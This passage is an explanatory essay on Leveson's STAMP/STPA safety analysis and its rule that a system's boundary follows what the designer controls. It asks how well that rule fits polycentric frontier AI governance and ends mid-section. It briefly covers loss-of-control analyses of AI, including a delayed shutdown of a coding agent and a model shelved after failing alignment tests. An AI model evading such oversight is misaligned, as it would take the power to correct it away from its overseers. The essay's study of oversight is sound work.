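# STAMP's controllability rule for system boundaries and how well it fits polycentric AI governance

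## What are STAMP and STPA, and what does it mean to model oversight as control?

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it for aircraft, spacecraft, chemical plants and other systems too complicated to make safe one part at a time. It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method engineers use to apply the theory to a system before anything goes wrong. Researchers have recently begun to use both on artificial intelligence and on the companies, regulators and courts around it.

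### Accidents in which nothing broke

Most older methods of safety analysis start from failure. Engineers divide the system into parts, work out how each part could fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, give the example of a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hurt someone. Engineers prevent the accident by interrupting this sequence, for example with thicker metal or a barrier. This approach works well as long as each part behaves the same way on its own as it does when connected to the others.

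Accidents often happen without any component failing. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, works through the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, as planned. The movement shook the sensors in the footpads, within their design limits, and they sent a brief signal to the computer. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines, as its specification required at touchdown. The lander was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the ground at 50 miles an hour. Neither the sensors nor the software had failed. The engineers had never written into the software's requirements that unfolding the legs produces false signals.

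In a more everyday case, a local rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on the state's ferries, the motion of the ferry triggered the device. The cars would not start at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson handles such cases by making the *safety constraint*, rather than the failure, the basic unit of analysis. A safety constraint is a condition that the system's behaviour has to satisfy. For the lander, one constraint was that the engines stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface, and nothing in the design enforced it. Broken parts still matter in STAMP, as one of several ways a constraint can go unenforced. Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that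 traditional methods found, and more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so this claim deserves some caution, but the lander and ferry examples don't depend on it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the argument to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) They argue that benchmark results and robustness tests measure properties of a component, and that a good component can still be part of a system that harms people. One of their cases is a model for deciding which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

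### The vocabulary of control

Leveson and Thomas explain control with a thermostat, and a thermostat in a rented flat will serve for all the terms that matter here.

The thermostat is the *controller*, and the air in the flat is the *controlled process*. Switching the boiler on or off is a *control action*, and the temperature reading from the sensor is *feedback*. The thermostat stores a figure for the current temperature and switches the boiler according to that figure. The stored figure is its *process model*, which is the controller's representation of the process. A human controller's process model is a set of beliefs.

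Process models can be wrong. Suppose the tenant puts a lamp under the hall sensor. The stored temperature rises to 21°C while the bedroom drops to 8°C. As in the Mars Polar Lander example, the fault is in the process model. The lamp, sensor and boiler all work, but the flat keeps getting colder.

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a water pipe freezing, bursting and flooding the flat. A *hazard* is a state of the system, such as rooms below 10°C, that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. The *environment* is whatever lies outside the system but can still affect whether the loss occurs. Here it includes the weather, because cold rooms lead to a flood only in a hard frost. The method separates hazards from losses because a heating engineer can do a lot about cold rooms but nothing about the frost. The safety constraint is the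 opposite of the hazard, so the rooms must stay at 10°C or above.

One control loop can sit above another. The tenant controls the thermostat by setting it, and the thermostat controls the air temperature. A *control structure* is a diagram of all the loops together, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up.

For any of these loops to work, the controller has to meet four conditions, which Thomas takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe it. If it lacks any one of these, it loses control. A landlord may have the money, the duty and the legal right to repair a boiler, but can't keep the pipes from freezing if no one reports that the boiler has stopped.

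### The four steps of STPA

**Define the purpose of the analysis.** Stakeholders say which losses they want to prevent. The analysts then define the system and its boundary, list its hazards (seven to ten at most, as a rule of thumb), and turn each hazard into a constraint.

**Model the control structure.** The analysts draw the controllers, their control actions and their feedback, starting with a few large boxes and adding detail later. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. For example, a controller may have to act without the feedback it needs or receive reports it can do nothing about, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same part of the system.

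**Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts go through every control action and look for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen, and hold that there are no others. In the flat:

- The thermostat does not switch the boiler on when the bedroom is below 10°C.
- It switches the boiler off when the bedroom is below 10°C.
- It switches the boiler on hours too late, after the pipe has begun to freeze.
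- It switches the boiler on in time but stops the heating too soon.

The context matters in each. Switching the boiler off is harmless at 20°C.

**Build loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how these things could happen. Some scenarios explain why a controller would act unsafely, as with the lamp under the sensor. Others explain why a sound command might have no effect: the thermostat switches the boiler on, but the gas supplier has cut off the gas. A scenario that stops at "the process model was wrong" is unfinished, because it doesn't identify anything to fix. The analyst has to trace the error to its cause, in this case the lamp. The remedies are then fairly obvious, such as moving the sensor or putting a second one in the bedroom.

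The analysts trace each scenario back to an unsafe control action or a command that had no effect, and from there to a hazard and a loss. Hazards are states of *the system*, so the choice of system boundary limits the rest of the analysis. Thomas places that choice inside the first box in a diagram of the method.

Suppose the thermostat's manufacturer does the analysis and draws the boundary around the thermostat, sensor and boiler. The landlord who chose that spot on the wall is then part of the environment, as is the tenant's unpaid gas bill. The analysis will probably recommend a better sensor and a low-temperature alarm. A wider boundary would also include the landlord and the council's housing inspector. The landlord has control actions too, such as ordering a repair, which may come late or not at all. The inspector depends on feedback, and tenants may be afraid to complain. The manufacturer's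 analysis would miss these problems however carefully the manufacturer did the other three steps.

STPA is iterative, so analysts can redraw the boundary, but the method seems better at catching mistakes in how they model what is inside it than mistakes in where they draw it. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an analyst mislabels a control action as feedback, the fourth step will still turn up the same scenarios. But a party left outside the boundary has no control actions to examine, and it enters the analysis only as a disturbance or a bad condition that the system has to withstand.

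### Control from the legislature down

Engineers in this tradition use "control" broadly. An interlock that prevents two valves from opening together is a control, and so is a maintenance schedule. Leveson and Thomas add social controls: government regulation, the courts, insurance, culture, individual self-interest, and the incentives that an organisation or society creates. In the flat, a law on heating rented homes affects the bedroom's temperature, and so does an insurer's refusal to pay for burst pipes in unheated buildings.

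An arrow in a control structure shows only that one party has a channel for directing another, not that the other will always obey. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, for example, but a pilot may disregard an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it.

In the same handbook, Leveson and Thomas also define control more narrowly, as purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually with some supervision and authority over whoever is below. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to react, but they still class the declaration as feedback because provoking a response isn't enough for control. This definition is hard to fully reconcile with their broad list, which includes culture, since culture makes no purposeful decisions and supervises nobody. Almost everyone controls something according to the list, but far fewer people meet the narrow test. The difference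 hardly matters for a thermostat, but it matters a lot when drawing a boundary according to who has control.

Leveson's generic control structure for a regulated, safety-critical industry runs from the legislature at the top to a physical process at the bottom. It has two columns, one for developing a product and one for operating it. The operating column looks roughly like this:

| Controller | How it acts on the level below | What feedback it gets |
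|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Legislation | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, news of accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions, industry and user associations | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Incident reports, operations and maintenance reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, company standards, resources | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Audit reports, problem reports, requests for changes |
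| Human operators and automated controllers | Commands to the equipment | Sensor readings and displays |

The physical process is below the last row. In the development column, project managers, designers and manufacturers take the place of the operating staff, and they must tell the operators whatever they assumed about how people would use the product.

The loops near the top are slow. A standard can take years to write or change, and the technology may have changed by then. A common response is to leave more decisions to the lower levels. Leveson requires that someone distribute responsibility for safety sensibly across the whole structure, but she does not insist on government regulation. In civil aviation, the manufacturers carry most of the responsibility, and the regulator checks that they are doing the work.

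Leveson and Thomas allow a control structure to have several controllers on one level, controllers that bypass the level beneath them, and two controllers that share a process but have no authority over each other. They note that in the last arrangement either controller can act quickly without going through a chain of command, but warn that responsibility can become diffuse, with each controller making assumptions about what the other will do.

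### AI oversight, and the missing designer

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers represent oversight of these companies as a control structure because much of what could go wrong depends on how the parts of the structure interact, including how staff review an AI system's work, how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it, and who keeps the rules up to date. Tests of the AI model alone do not cover these interactions.

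In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), for example, apply STPA to a generic developer whose own engineers use an AI coding agent. One unsafe control action they identify is the company's safety and security team ordering the shutdown of a running agent too late, after it has produced something dangerous. In one scenario, the team sees the problem in time but has to wait for the company's decision procedure. In another, the warning sits in a queue. In both scenarios, every person and program may be following the company's rules.

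de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, work at the other end of the scale, on software that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They value STAMP because it puts very different safeguards into one picture, from technical risk assessments and the discretion of a caseworker to complaints procedures and regulation.

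Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts of the system over which its designers have some control. This rule is easy to apply to a thermostat, whose designers are known, but hard to apply to the oversight of frontier AI, which nobody designed. Developers, legislatures, regulators and courts each decide some matters for themselves, evaluators and civil society groups put pressure on them from outside, and no one is in charge of all the rest. Political scientists call this arrangement polycentric governance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists systems "where no single controller exists" among the cases it has not yet fully addressed.

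Leveson and Thomas explain that STAMP is based on systems theory because it suits systems that people create on purpose, while complexity theory better fits communities and other social systems that no one designed. AI oversight is a mix of the two. People design its parts, such as a company's procedure for reviewing code or a statute, but no one designed the arrangement those parts form. An analyst who wants to follow the boundary rule must therefore first decide whom to treat as the designer.

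## What does the controllability rule say, and what is it for?

The controllability rule has two versions. In the earlier one, from a book on STAMP, Leveson advised analysts to draw the boundary around "the conditions related to the accident over which the system designer has some control". In the 2018 handbook, she and Thomas advised them to include "the parts of the system over which the system designers have some control". Both versions describe the most *useful* boundary, and the handbook version is limited to engineering.

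The earlier wording, which refers to conditions, is easier to follow than the later wording, which refers to parts. A condition can be anything an accident depends on, such as a stuck valve, the wind direction, or the distance from a factory to the nearest house. An analyst can start from an accident, list its conditions, and sort them by whether the designer can do anything about them. The later wording is circular if taken literally, because an analyst cannot list a system's parts before deciding where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas presumably meant the same procedure, since their example works the same way.

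Sorting conditions also allows a finer division than sorting parts, because a single part's behaviour can depend on conditions both inside and outside the system boundary. A pilot is one part of a system that includes a device for warning pilots when another aircraft comes too close. The device's designer has some control over what pilots do, through the design of the warnings, but none over how airlines select and train them.

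Both versions require only "some control", and neither sets a threshold. The later version makes the boundary harder to draw. Leveson first wrote that accidents may involve aspects of the environment over which the designer has no control, but she and Thomas changed this to "only partial control or no control at all". Something under the designer's partial control therefore seems to fit both inside and outside the system. For example, a chemical company that can object to plans for new houses beside its plant has some influence over where people live, though the council decides. Whether the houses are inside the system depends on how much influence is enough, which the analyst has to decide case by case.

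### Why the boundary should follow control

Leveson starts from the claim that a system is an abstraction. Pipes, people and weather exist whether or not anyone studies them, but someone has to decide which of them to treat as one system. That person can draw the boundary anywhere, and Leveson calls the choice arbitrary. The Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide for software teams, applies the same idea to programs, where the boundary need not match any concrete separation in the software and may mark only a division of responsibility.

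The choice of boundary still matters because moving it changes which states count as hazards. People in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard, but for Leveson the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. Ladkin (1998), who examined the logic of her definitions, explains this preference by noting that engineers can build an aircraft that detects the mountain and climbs over it, but can do very little about where the mountain is.

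Safety engineers identify hazards so that someone can eliminate or control them. If designers are to do this, the hazards have to lie within what Leveson calls the designer's *design space*, the range of things that design decisions can change. To give designers tasks they can carry out, the analyst has to draw the system boundary around what the designers control.

For the same practical reason, Leveson rejects some engineers' broader definition of a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm. An aircraft in flight meets that definition, but nobody can design an air transport system in which the planes stay on the ground. She therefore limits hazards to states the system should never be in, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation.

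The boundary is chosen for its usefulness, so an analyst who draws it elsewhere has made no factual error. Every environment influences the system inside it, so pointing to an outside influence doesn't show that the boundary is wrong. A critic has to argue that a different boundary would be more useful, and say to whom. Leveson has the designer in mind, but a lawyer working out who should pay compensation might reasonably want another boundary.

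Designers also can't ignore what the analyst leaves outside the system boundary. Because the definition of a hazard assumes the worst case, the designer of a chemical plant has to plan for wind that blows towards the nearest town. In related advice, the Eclipse Foundation tells software teams that they may leave a hazard they can't control out of their own analysis, but should still write it down because someone else may have to manage the risk. The team may also be able to make the loss less severe.

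### Ladkin's three-part system

Ladkin calls the rule the "boundary assumption" and illustrates it with an airport, whose manager can clear snow from the runway but can't change the weather. Ladkin objects to engineers then using the division between system and environment to work out risk, and demonstrates the problem with a very simple system, which is easiest to picture as three dials.

Each dial can move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but never back. One dial moves at a time, and every available move is equally likely. The first two dials are the system and the third is the environment. The system starts at 1-1, and the third dial is equally likely to start at 1, 2 or 3. A loss occurs if the dials ever read 1-2-3.

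In the 1990s, Leveson defined a hazard as a system state that leads *inevitably* to an accident under some conditions in the environment. The only such state here is 1-2, where a loss follows if the third dial turns to 3 before anything else moves. State 1-1 does not qualify because, even with the third dial already at 3, the first dial might move next and take the system out of danger.

Ladkin then adds up the ways of reaching the loss:

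| Route to the loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system reaches 1-2, and then the third dial moves to 3 | 5/81, about 6% |
| The third dial is already at 3, and then the system moves from 1-1 to 1-2 | 13/54, about 24% |
| Either route | 49/162, about 30% |

In roughly four out of five losses, the system was never in a hazardous state beforehand. An engineer therefore can't calculate the risk of a loss by combining the probability of the hazard with the chance that it leads to an accident, even though the standard definitions of the time required this.

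This is a problem for the calculation more than for the boundary. In every losing run, the first two dials end at 1-2. A designer who makes that reading impossible prevents all the losses, including the 24%, without touching the third dial. Ladkin's system has to pass through 1-2 to reach its goal of 1-3, so the designer would have to change how it works, but Ladkin treats that feature as incidental. STAMP also doesn't depend on the calculation. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures.

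### The chemical plant

Leveson's main example of the rule is a chemical plant near a town. If toxic gas escapes, whether residents die depends on the speed and direction of the wind, where people live, and how well the community has prepared for an emergency. The plant's designers control whether the gas gets out, so Leveson draws the boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. If the hazard were defined as the deaths themselves, the designers would also have to answer for the weather and the emergency services.

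The housing around a plant can change long after the designers have finished. A company may build a dangerous plant far from any town, and people may then move closer to be near their jobs or because the land is cheap. If the hazard included the distance to the nearest house, the plant could become hazardous without any change to the plant itself. Under the narrower definition, the designers have to prevent releases whether or not anyone lives nearby yet.

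The designers keep one duty that crosses the boundary. They have to supply the information that others need to plan for an emergency.

Now suppose the local or state government does the analysis. It can use zoning laws to keep houses away from the plant, and it can provide for evacuation and medical treatment. The same rule gives it a larger system:

| Condition | For the plant's designers | For a government analysing the larger system |
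|---|---|---|
| Release of chemicals | Inside, through the design of the plant | Inside, through approvals and inspections |
| Where people live | Outside | Inside, through zoning |
| Evacuation and medical treatment | Outside, though the designers supply information | Inside |
| Wind | Outside | Outside |

The government could then list hazards that would make no sense for the plant alone, such as a neighbourhood within reach of a release with only one road out. The wind stays outside the system boundary in both analyses, so both parties have to plan for the worst wind conditions. Both also have some responsibility for the release, but the designers produce the design, while the government might only approve it and inspect the result.

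In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas retell the example with a nuclear power plant and add a hedge. They write that engineers cannot control the wind and *may* not be able to control the location of the city. The hedge is right because a company can choose the plant's distance from the city while it is selecting a site, but not after it has built the plant. If the company followed the rule, it would draw a wider boundary at the start of the project than it would ten years later.

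### What a narrow boundary costs

Leveson writes that engineers should also analyse the larger system, including its social and political parts, and she does not offer the rule as a reason to analyse only the plant.

Any system can be part of a larger one, whose designers control more of what leads to an accident and can pass safety requirements down. Leveson's limit on designers' responsibility depends on someone doing this. Once analysts have fixed the boundaries, she holds designers responsible only for the factors they can control, but these include any safety requirements passed down to them. Sometimes a government sets these requirements directly. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires the makers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident.

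An automatic door shows why the requirements have to come from the larger system. A manufacturer who looks only at the door will find one obvious hazard, that it closes on somebody. In a building, the door must also let people out during a fire. On a train, it must not open while the train is moving or out of line with the platform, but it must open between stations in an emergency. Nobody could work out the train's hazards by studying the door alone. The requirement to stay shut when the train isn't at a platform also conflicts with the requirement to open in an emergency, and someone with a view of the whole train has to reconcile them.

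Software teams face an extreme form of this problem. The Eclipse Foundation points out that software does not usually injure anyone on its own, because it has to run inside something, such as a car. For a team writing one component, the processor and the operating system may both be part of the environment, and the injury the team wants to prevent may not be visible at the level of the component.

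Air traffic has two nested systems with different lists of hazards. TCAS, an aircraft's collision avoidance system, tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers considered six hazards, including that TCAS might contribute to a near collision, cause the pilot to lose control, or interfere with ground controllers. Leveson lists eight hazards for ground-based air traffic control, including aircraft flying too close together, entering a runway without clearance, and flying into dangerous weather. The TCAS designers can do nothing about aircraft entering a runway without clearance, so they can leave that hazard to the ground controllers.

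A narrow boundary can also make a hazard harder to control. For example, the remedy for a hazard in launching a spacecraft might lie in the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system, or some mixture of these. A team that considers only the spacecraft has to find the whole remedy there, and may have to compromise the design more than if a change in procedure had helped control the hazard.

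Hospitals have a similar problem with tubing. Staff can connect a tube for medication, oxygen or nutrition to the wrong line because hospitals use universal connectors, which are cheaper but fit everything. Leveson, in *Safety-III* (2026), compares two remedies. Hospital policies can make wrong connections rarer but probably cannot end them, whereas tubes that physically do not fit the wrong line would eliminate the hazard. Nurses may have some say over the policies but very little over connector shape, so an analysis built around what nurses control would miss the better remedy. Leveson also criticizes healthcare safety work more broadly for concentrating mostly on doctors and nurses, who have only limited control over how hospitals run.

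The rule determines where to draw the boundary once the analyst has picked a designer, so it does not protect the analyst from this mistake. Choosing between the hospital and the company that makes the tubes is a separate decision, and it probably affects the results more.

### A different designer at each level

Legislatures and regulators are near the top of Leveson's generic control structure. The designers of a product don't control these bodies and, if anything, are controlled by them. Under the rule, the designers of a chemical plant should treat the government as part of the environment, but Leveson's own models of chemical plants put it inside the system.

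Her analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands is a good example. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The chemicals did react, and the pressure rose. An automatic system then shut the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded.

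Leveson's examples of hazards at a chemical plant, a runaway reaction and an uncontrolled release, are ones a plant designer would recognise. But her control structure for Moerdijk includes government controls as well as physical, operational and managerial ones. Partly because they lacked resources, Dutch regulators left companies to identify their own shortcomings and used annual inspections mainly to check that the right documents existed. The plant's designers could not control how the regulators carried out inspections.

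NASA's case is similar. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the agency set up a new management structure to keep safety decisions separate from budgets and schedules. Leveson's model of that structure puts Congress and the White House at the top, although NASA controls neither. Congress approves the agency's head and sets its budget.

The same difficulty appears within one article, Leveson and Stephanopoulos's *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (2014). They argue that engineers have to address safety within the scope of an operating plant, seen as a system. They also argue that nobody can explain an accident without examining everyone involved, up to insurers, regulators and legislators. Their account of the Bhopal disaster makes a good case for looking that far up. The plant had a scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms,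 and none of them worked on the day. Financial and other pressures had reduced maintenance, and the refrigeration was off to save money. An audit had noted many of these problems two years earlier. But a designer who installs a refrigeration system has little control over a manager who later switches it off.

One way to reconcile the rule with these models is to read it as determining the hazards but not the controllers. The hazard would stay at the plant, and the diagram would show everyone who helps to prevent it, however distant. This reading fits Leveson's examples fairly well. It fits the handbook less well, because Leveson and Thomas define a control structure as a model of *the system*, so anything in that model should be inside the system's boundary.

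The other way is to change the designer at each level. A company designs the plant, a regulator designs the rules for companies, and a legislature designs the regulator. Each can apply the rule from its own position, as the government did in the chemical plant example. Leveson's remark that higher-level systems control the larger hazards suggests that she has something like this in mind. This approach works as long as there is a designer at the next level up, but a whole society has no designer above it.

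Leveson recognises that social controls on safety often evolve without anyone designing them. In the earlier book she argues that engineers can still analyse and redesign such controls, and she uses the regulation of medicines as an example. Everyone involved appears to have good intentions and does as well as the existing incentives allow, but the combined result is not what is best for the public. She compares this to air traffic, where queues can form at a busy airport if every aircraft takes its own best route, so air traffic control has to direct each of them for the benefit of the whole. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an air traffic controller can redirect the aircraft, while no one has the same authority over drug companies, doctors, regulators and the legislature together.

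A system with no single designer can still be redesigned, at least in part. In *Safety-III*, Leveson cites a 2014 report by the US health department which found that significant gains in patient safety had come from changes to the structure of healthcare, including incentives, payments and the sharing of information. This is evidence that parties who control different parts of a system, such as payments, can each improve their own part, but it doesn't show where an analyst should draw the boundary of the whole system.

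Carlucci and colleagues, who apply STPA to AI, replace "designer" with "stakeholders" and take the system to be whatever the stakeholders have some degree of control over. This can widen the boundary considerably, because stakeholders in STPA can include anyone with something to lose. At the chemical plant, they would include the residents and the local government, so zoning and evacuation would move inside the boundary and little except the wind would remain outside.

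*From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI, has a different list: designers, developers, engineers and automated agents. An automated agent may run part of a system that it had no role in designing, so this version counts control over operation as well as design. Leveson and Thomas had already moved partly in this direction when they wrote in their checklist that hazards should refer to factors that designers *and operators* can control or manage. Different people often control operation and design. The operators at Moerdijk, for example, could turn up the heat, and did so when it was already too high, but they could not add the temperature sensors that the reactor lacked.

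## Who controls what in frontier AI oversight?

Frontier AI oversight has no overall designer, so an analyst who follows the controllability rule has to ask what each party controls. It also matters whether these parties form one system or merely act on the same few companies.

### Where the idea of polycentric governance comes from

The term "polycentric" entered political science through an argument about American cities. Many metropolitan areas had a patchwork of towns, counties and special districts with overlapping powers. Reformers called this chaotic and wanted one government for each area. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed that such an area might have an order of its own. They called such an area polycentric, meaning it had many formally independent centres of decision-making.

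They treated whether the centres form a system as "an empirical question in particular cases", a phrase Elinor Ostrom (2010) quotes in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture. The centres work as a system to the extent that they take account of each other when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or use a central mechanism to settle conflicts. Ostrom had studied an example on the Californian coast, where water companies, city utilities and oil companies were drawing too much from one groundwater basin and seawater was getting in. The parties met every month in a private water association, faced each other in court, and went to the legislature and then to the voters to set up a special district to replenish the basin.

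These water users had no common boss, but they shared a legislature and courts. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected these shared legal institutions. To fill the gap, he drew on Michael Polanyi, who seems to have coined the term. For Polanyi, the members of a polycentric order act independently and adjust to one another *within a general system of rules*. Traders in a market, for example, take orders from nobody, but they need someone to enforce property rights and contracts.

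In *Polycentricity*, Aligica and Tarko (2012) define a polycentric system partly by its shared rules. They argue that without rules that the members accept, a collection of independent centres may be just violent anarchy. They also define insiders as those subject to the same system of rules. A judge in a commercial dispute is outside the market, because the judge has powers that no trader has, but also connects the market to the legal system.

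Leveson's rule draws a system's boundary where someone's control ends, whereas Aligica and Tarko draw it where a set of rules stops applying, so their method doesn't need a designer. The results can differ a good deal. By Aligica and Tarko's test, a chemical plant and the houses next to it are in the same system if the same planning law covers both, even though the plant's designers don't control the houses.

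An arrangement can be polycentric without working well. McGinnis, a political scientist in the Ostroms' tradition, proposes defining polycentricity without requiring an orderly outcome, because nobody can assume that order will result.

### Does AI oversight have a common set of rules?

Frontier AI oversight is clearly polycentric in the loose sense that it has several centres and none is in charge. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Who Can Say No?*, pointing out that the chain from a model to its computing power, applications and deployment crosses borders, and that no organisation holds all of it. The stricter sense, which also requires shared rules, is harder to satisfy.

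The sharpest doubts come from Chesterman (2026). *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance and objects to how often Maas writes about what "we" should do. States and companies have different kinds of power and different incentives, and they follow no common plan. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers coordinated governance unlikely without a crisis. In its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models.

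Turbov (2026) sees more order, arguing that a distributed global architecture is already emerging as different forums work on the same problems without insisting on uniform regulation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls polycentric governance a viable alternative to a global agreement, and suggests starting with arrangements between two countries or among a few laboratories. Because this is a recommendation, it provides little evidence about whether existing governance efforts work together.

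In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework and said that recent frontier AI laws from California, New York and Illinois have common requirements and align with international approaches. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. She replied that the state laws, the EU's code of practice and the federal testing centre do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. OpenAI also had a reason to find a consensus, since it wanted Congress to copy the state laws into federal law and then override the states.

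Khan is probably right about the details, but her point doesn't settle whether AI oversight is polycentric. Aligica and Tarko require general rules that cover every member, but they say explicitly that members need not follow identical rules in every situation. For example, two states can define a serious incident differently and still be subject to the same constitution.

The condition therefore seems to hold in some places and fail in others. One constitution and one system of federal courts bind an AI company, California's attorney general and the US Commerce Department, even though the three may agree on very little. Vincent Ostrom treated that constitution as a design for polycentric order because it gives each part of government the means to limit the others. The European Union has its own treaties and courts, but nothing comparable covers the United States, the European Union and China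 together.

Frontier AI oversight is thus better described as several polycentric systems that share some members. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the American system and, because they sell in Europe, also to the European one. A Chinese laboratory that sells only in China would be outside both, although its models could contribute to the same losses.

Even the American system is under strain. Aligica and Tarko think fights over who has authority in which territory are one way polycentricity can break down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the tension between federal policy and states such as California and New York as unresolved. But as BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* explains, an executive order can't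 override a state law by itself, so the administration needs court rulings. As long as both sides accept that, they are fighting over authority under shared rules.

### A system of systems without a manager

Systems engineers had a similar problem with large networks. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, wanted to know when a collection of systems needs different engineering from a single complicated system. Size and distance turned out to be poor guides. Maier relied on two properties of the parts instead:

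- *Operational independence*: the parts could do something useful on their own if someone took the whole apart.
- *Managerial independence*: separate bodies do run the parts, at least partly for purposes of their own.

A missile fails this test because its motor and sensor are useless on their own. An air defence network passes if its radars and missile batteries can and do operate separately.

Most of the parties in AI oversight can clearly operate independently. Courts would still decide cases without AI companies, and the companies would still sell models without regulators. Outside evaluators are less clearly independent, because a group that exists to test frontier models needs a laboratory to give it access. If the laboratory also pays for the work, the group's managerial independence is doubtful too.

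Maier then sorts systems of systems by who manages the whole. In a *directed* system, a central manager runs the whole for set purposes and the parts normally follow, as in most air defence networks. A *collaborative* system has agreed purposes and may have a central body, but that body cannot force anyone to take part. Maier's example is the Internet, whose standards body cannot enforce the technical standards it writes. A *virtual* system has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. In a national economy, for example, politicians try to shape the result, but it depends mostly on many people's separate decisions.

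AI oversight as a whole is closest to the virtual type. No authority covers all of it, and the parties want different things. The December 2025 order is meant to sustain American dominance in AI with as little regulation as possible, while California has passed its own law and gone to court. The parties probably all want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much risk to accept, who decides, and whether to slow down.

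The fit isn't perfect, because Maier expects a virtual system to hold together through "relatively invisible mechanisms", and a fine of hundreds of millions of euros is easy to see. But his types depend on whether the *centre* can coerce the parts. In AI oversight, several bodies can coerce a laboratory but none can coerce all the others, so the whole can be virtual even though some relationships inside it involve commands. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, adds a fourth type, *acknowledged*, in which the whole has a designated manager but the parts keep their own owners and budgets. It also notes that most real cases mix the types and change over time.

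Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that anyone ever has the authority that Maier's term "directed" implies, and classifies systems by their form of governance instead. His loosest class is the coalition, whose members have no formal governing body but cooperate informally to keep the system running. This describes some dealings between AI laboratories and evaluators, but it poorly describes the relationship between a laboratory and a state that is suing it.

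Choosing the wrong type leads people to overestimate their control. Maier's example is the International Space Station. NASA was responsible for assembling the station, which relied on a single Russian component to stay in orbit, but NASA had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency delivered that component on time or at all. More generally, Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation across organisations that does not reliably happen. An analyst who makes the same mistake about AI will draw a control arrow between two organisations when one can only make requests of the other.

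### Three strengths of control

Leveson and Thomas's phrase "some control" doesn't distinguish a command from a request, so it helps to classify the levers before deciding whose control to count. A lever is *direct* if its holder can change what happens without waiting for anyone else, *dependent* if another body has to act before the lever has any effect, and *persuasive* if the other party is free to ignore it.

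Persuasion may not count as control under Leveson and Thomas's narrower definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar view from the study of institutions. They hold that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They do not count warning, auditing or publishing as control. Their timing condition is useful here because some of the strongest legal powers over AI work only after the harm has occurred.

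### What the laboratories control

Laboratories have the widest direct control because they decide what to train, how to test it, what safeguards to add and when to release it. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did not need anybody's permission, and nobody outside the company could have made the same decision so early, because few outsiders would have known the test results.

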